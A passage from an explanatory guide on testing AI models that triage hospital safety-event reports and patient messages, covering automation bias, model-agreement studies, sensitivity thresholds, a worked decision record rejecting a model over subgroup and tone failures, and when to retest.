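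*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) seems to contradict this. In its trial, pathologists using an image model changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 0.6% of observations. Much of the contrast arises because that figure covers all observations, including the many in which the model was right. The dermatologists abandoned right answers in 3% of all their decisions, which is still five times as often but far below the 35% of cases in which they gave way to wrong advice.

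Evidence from real care remains scarce, as Basu (2026) points out. One real-world randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable sign in physicians' notes that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. Staff may also stop using a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an emergency department pilot in which clinicians' use declined steadily over four weeks.

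None of these experiments used safety-event reports, so the hospital group should run its own. Each specialist could read 40 old reports, half with the model's label and half without, with the halves swapped for other specialists. Some of the labels should be wrong, including several severe reports marked "not severe". The group can compare how many severe reports the specialists recognise with and without labels. The test will probably understate how often wrong labels lead specialists to miss severe reports, because readers soon become suspicious if a quarter of the labels are wrong, whereas in real use only about one "not severe" label in 1,000 would be wrong.

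To reduce the risk further, the software should hide the model's labels from the specialist who reads the unflagged reports within 30 days, since the specialist doesn't need them. Flags carry the opposite risk, that specialists may start to skim flagged reports because, with a positive predictive value of 15%, 85% of them are not severe. The group should check each month how long flagged reports wait.

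### Using the model for part of the task

A hospital can also give the model a smaller job, such as deciding the easy cases and sending the rest to people. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether agreement between two models can identify the easy cases. The test used 300 messages from a public collection of questions to online doctors. The four possible labels were self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours ("urgent"), and emergency care.

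They also compared prompted models with small classifiers trained on 700 other messages. The table shows the average F-score across the four labels and the results for the 26 emergencies. Labelling an emergency as self-care or a routine visit counts as a serious miss.

| Model | Average F-score | Emergencies recognised | Serious misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-count classifier, trained on a balanced subset | 0.32 | 17 | 7 |
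| BioBERT, trained | 0.38 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.40 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.44 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.46 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |

The prompted models did better, and their lack of serious misses matters more than the modest difference in F-score. However, the true rate of serious misses could be as high as 11%, because there were only 26 emergencies. The comparison was also unfair to the classifiers, which learned from labels assigned by another Claude model. Zhou and Li checked that model's labels for the 300 test messages and changed 38% of them. No clinician checked the final labels.

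Zhou and Li then formed five pairs of model set-ups. The pairs disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages, which would go to a person. When a pair agreed, the reliability of the label depended on which label it was.

| Label both models chose | Share correct, across the five pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Routine visit | 54% to 63% |
| Urgent | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency | 45% to 56% |

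Most of the wrong "urgent" labels were probably false alarms. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Llama agreed on "urgent" for 66 messages and were wrong on 49. GPT-4o-mini under-triaged only 16 of all 300 messages, so at least 33 of those 49 were less urgent than the label. Wrong self-care labels are more worrying because they can only be under-triage. Accepting self-care labels automatically would have spared staff 47 to 75 of the 300 messages, with one to seven errors. Zhou and Li suggest considering this only with regular audits, and want people to review every urgent or emergency label.

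Agreement between tools worked much less well on real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 13 tools, including current commercial models and trained classifiers, on 2,000 text messages. Three physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. Sending clinicians every message that at least two tools flagged would have caught 94% of the hazards, but clinicians would have had to read 88% of the messages. Reading a random 88% would have caught about 88% of the hazards. The other 244 messages still contained 10 hazards.

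So few of the hospital group's reports are severe that the share of agreed labels that are correct would be as uninformative as plain accuracy. The group has to count the severe reports that both models label as not severe.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that letting a model withhold its answer when it is unsure increased false negatives. Staff may take a missing label as reassurance, so the group is right to treat "cannot tell" as a flag.

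A simpler restriction is to let the model raise urgency but never lower it. In the hospital group, specialists would still read every report that staff marked as severe, plus any others the model flagged. Suppose the model flags 57 of the 60 severe reports that staff marked and 33 of the 40 that they didn't. Suppose also that 120 of its 495 false alarms are reports that staff had already wrongly marked as severe.

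| Reports read on the day they arrive | Severe reports read | False alarms | Cost at 50 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menu only | 60 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Model only | 90 | 495 | 995 |
| Menu plus model | 93 | 575 | 925 |

Keeping the menu adds 83 reports a year to those the model flags, or about seven more hours of reading, and catches three severe reports that the model misses. A model error then can't delay a report that staff have marked. This protection weakens if staff fill in the menu carelessly because they expect the model to correct their mistakes, so the group should keep measuring the menu's own sensitivity.

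The group may also decide to keep the model for letters only. This is a good outcome if the tests show that the model adds little to the menu, or that nobody has time to read its flags.

### The decision record

As with the cost ratio, the group should set its acceptance thresholds before it sees any results. Basu and colleagues did this. For a tool working without a physician, they required sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%, a standard based on the trial of an autonomous eye-screening device. For a tool whose flags clinicians would review, they required only a sensitivity of at least 80%. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy calculated from the published counts.

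| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 86% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 99% | 91% |
| Flagging nothing | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Gemini had the highest accuracy of the three models but found only 3 of the 165 hazards. Neither of the other two came close to the required sensitivity. The physicians agreed well with each other about what counted as a hazard, yet even classifiers trained on the physicians' labels did little better than chance. The models may therefore have used a different definition of a hazard from the physicians', and a hospital should rule this out before concluding that the model is at fault.

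The minimum sensitivity should depend on what happens to missed cases. With the hospital group's menu, 40 severe reports a year go unread on the day they arrive. The group decides that a replacement must at least halve that number, even on a pessimistic reading of the test, so the lower bound on sensitivity must be at least 80%. That minimum would be far too low if nobody read the unflagged reports later.

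This is the group's record, with results from the earlier examples. The group ran the silent trial while collecting older reports about patients who needed an interpreter.

| **Proposed use** | **The model replaces the menu in choosing which reports specialists read on the day** | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
| Accuracy | At least 90%, at the manager's request | 95% | Pass |
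| Sensitivity | Lower bound of at least 80% | 90 of 100, lower bound 84% | Pass |
| False-alarm workload | At most 600 a year, or 50 hours' reading | 495, or 41 hours | Pass |
| Cost at 50 to 1 | Below the menu's 2,200 | 995 | Pass |
| Silent trial | At least 20 of 25 severe reports flagged | 23 of 25 | Pass |
| Subgroup gap | Sensitivity for patients who needed an interpreter at most 10 points below that for others | 75% against 92%, a gap of 17 points | **Fail** |
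| Flips towards less urgent | A change of tone removes the flag from at most 2% of reports, beyond the repeat-run rate | 7% | **Fail** |
| Specialists with and without labels | No more severe reports missed with labels than without | Not run after the two failures | None |
| **Decision** | **Do not replace the menu. The head of patient safety signs, and the manager who proposed the change does not** | | |

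The model passes on accuracy, overall sensitivity and workload, but it still fails because of its errors on reports about patients who needed an interpreter and on reports written in an emotional tone. The overall figures don't show these errors.

The group could still try the model as an addition to the menu. Patients who needed an interpreter would lose nothing, though they would gain less than others. But this is a different use, so it needs its own record, including a limit on the combined workload. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends starting such uses small, with stopping criteria set in advance. The group could begin at one hospital and pause if the model misses six or more of the first 25 severe reports.

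### When to test again

Test results apply to the version the hospital group tested. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* limits its findings to the prompts, model configurations, interfaces and period it studied. The group should write down in advance which changes require a new test.

| Change | What the group repeats |
| --- | --- |
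| New model version | The old reports used for the robustness test, the subgroup comparison and a short silent trial |
| New prompt or definition of "severe" | The full test, on severe reports that nobody used to write the prompt |
| New site | A test on local reports, then a local silent trial |
| New user group, such as patients filing their own reports | Sensitivity and robustness on reports from that group |
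| New use of the label, such as no longer reading unflagged reports | Everything, starting with the task definition |

A supplier may update or withdraw a model when it doesn't suit the hospital. The contract should require notice, and the group should keep the menu working so that it can switch the model off the same day. Running a fixed set of old reports through the model every month will reveal an unannounced change much sooner than live results would, because only about two severe reports arrive each week.

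There is no agreed schedule for such checks. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that reviews widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify how often to check or when to act. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire models in practice.

### The cost of waiting

Testing delays useful tools, and the delay can harm patients. In the Istanbul study, the nurses missed 81 of 129 critical children in a month, and ChatGPT 4o missed 22. If those figures hold up, a hospital that spends a year on tests protects its patients from the model's errors but leaves them exposed to more frequent human ones. Hospitals should not require a model to be free of errors, because their present systems make so many.

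The hospital group can estimate the risks of waiting and of switching too soon. If the model works as well on live reports as it did on the old ones, replacing the menu would cut the number of severe reports left unread on the day from 40 a year to 10. A three-month silent trial would therefore delay the reading of seven or eight severe reports that the model would have caught. But if the model found only 30 of every 100 severe reports in live use, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the Medicaid hazards, replacing the menu would leave 70 a year unread on the day, 30 more than now. The specialists might not notice for months, because the missed reports would not be in the pile they read first.

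Without a test on real cases, the group can't tell which of these models it has. Basu and colleagues also tested models on 41 scenarios written by physicians. When they added similar labelled messages to the prompt, Claude and GPT-5.5 found all 27 hazards in the scenarios. With the same help, the two models found only 22% and 26% of the hazards in real messages. The current system needs the same testing, because a hospital that has never measured the sensitivity of its nurses or its menu can't claim that the model is better or worse.

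The group can shorten the wait by running the silent trial while specialists are still labelling old reports. It can also start with the use that does the least harm when the model is wrong. If the model can only add reports to the day's reading, a false alarm takes five minutes of a specialist's time, and specialists still read any report the model misses at the usual time.
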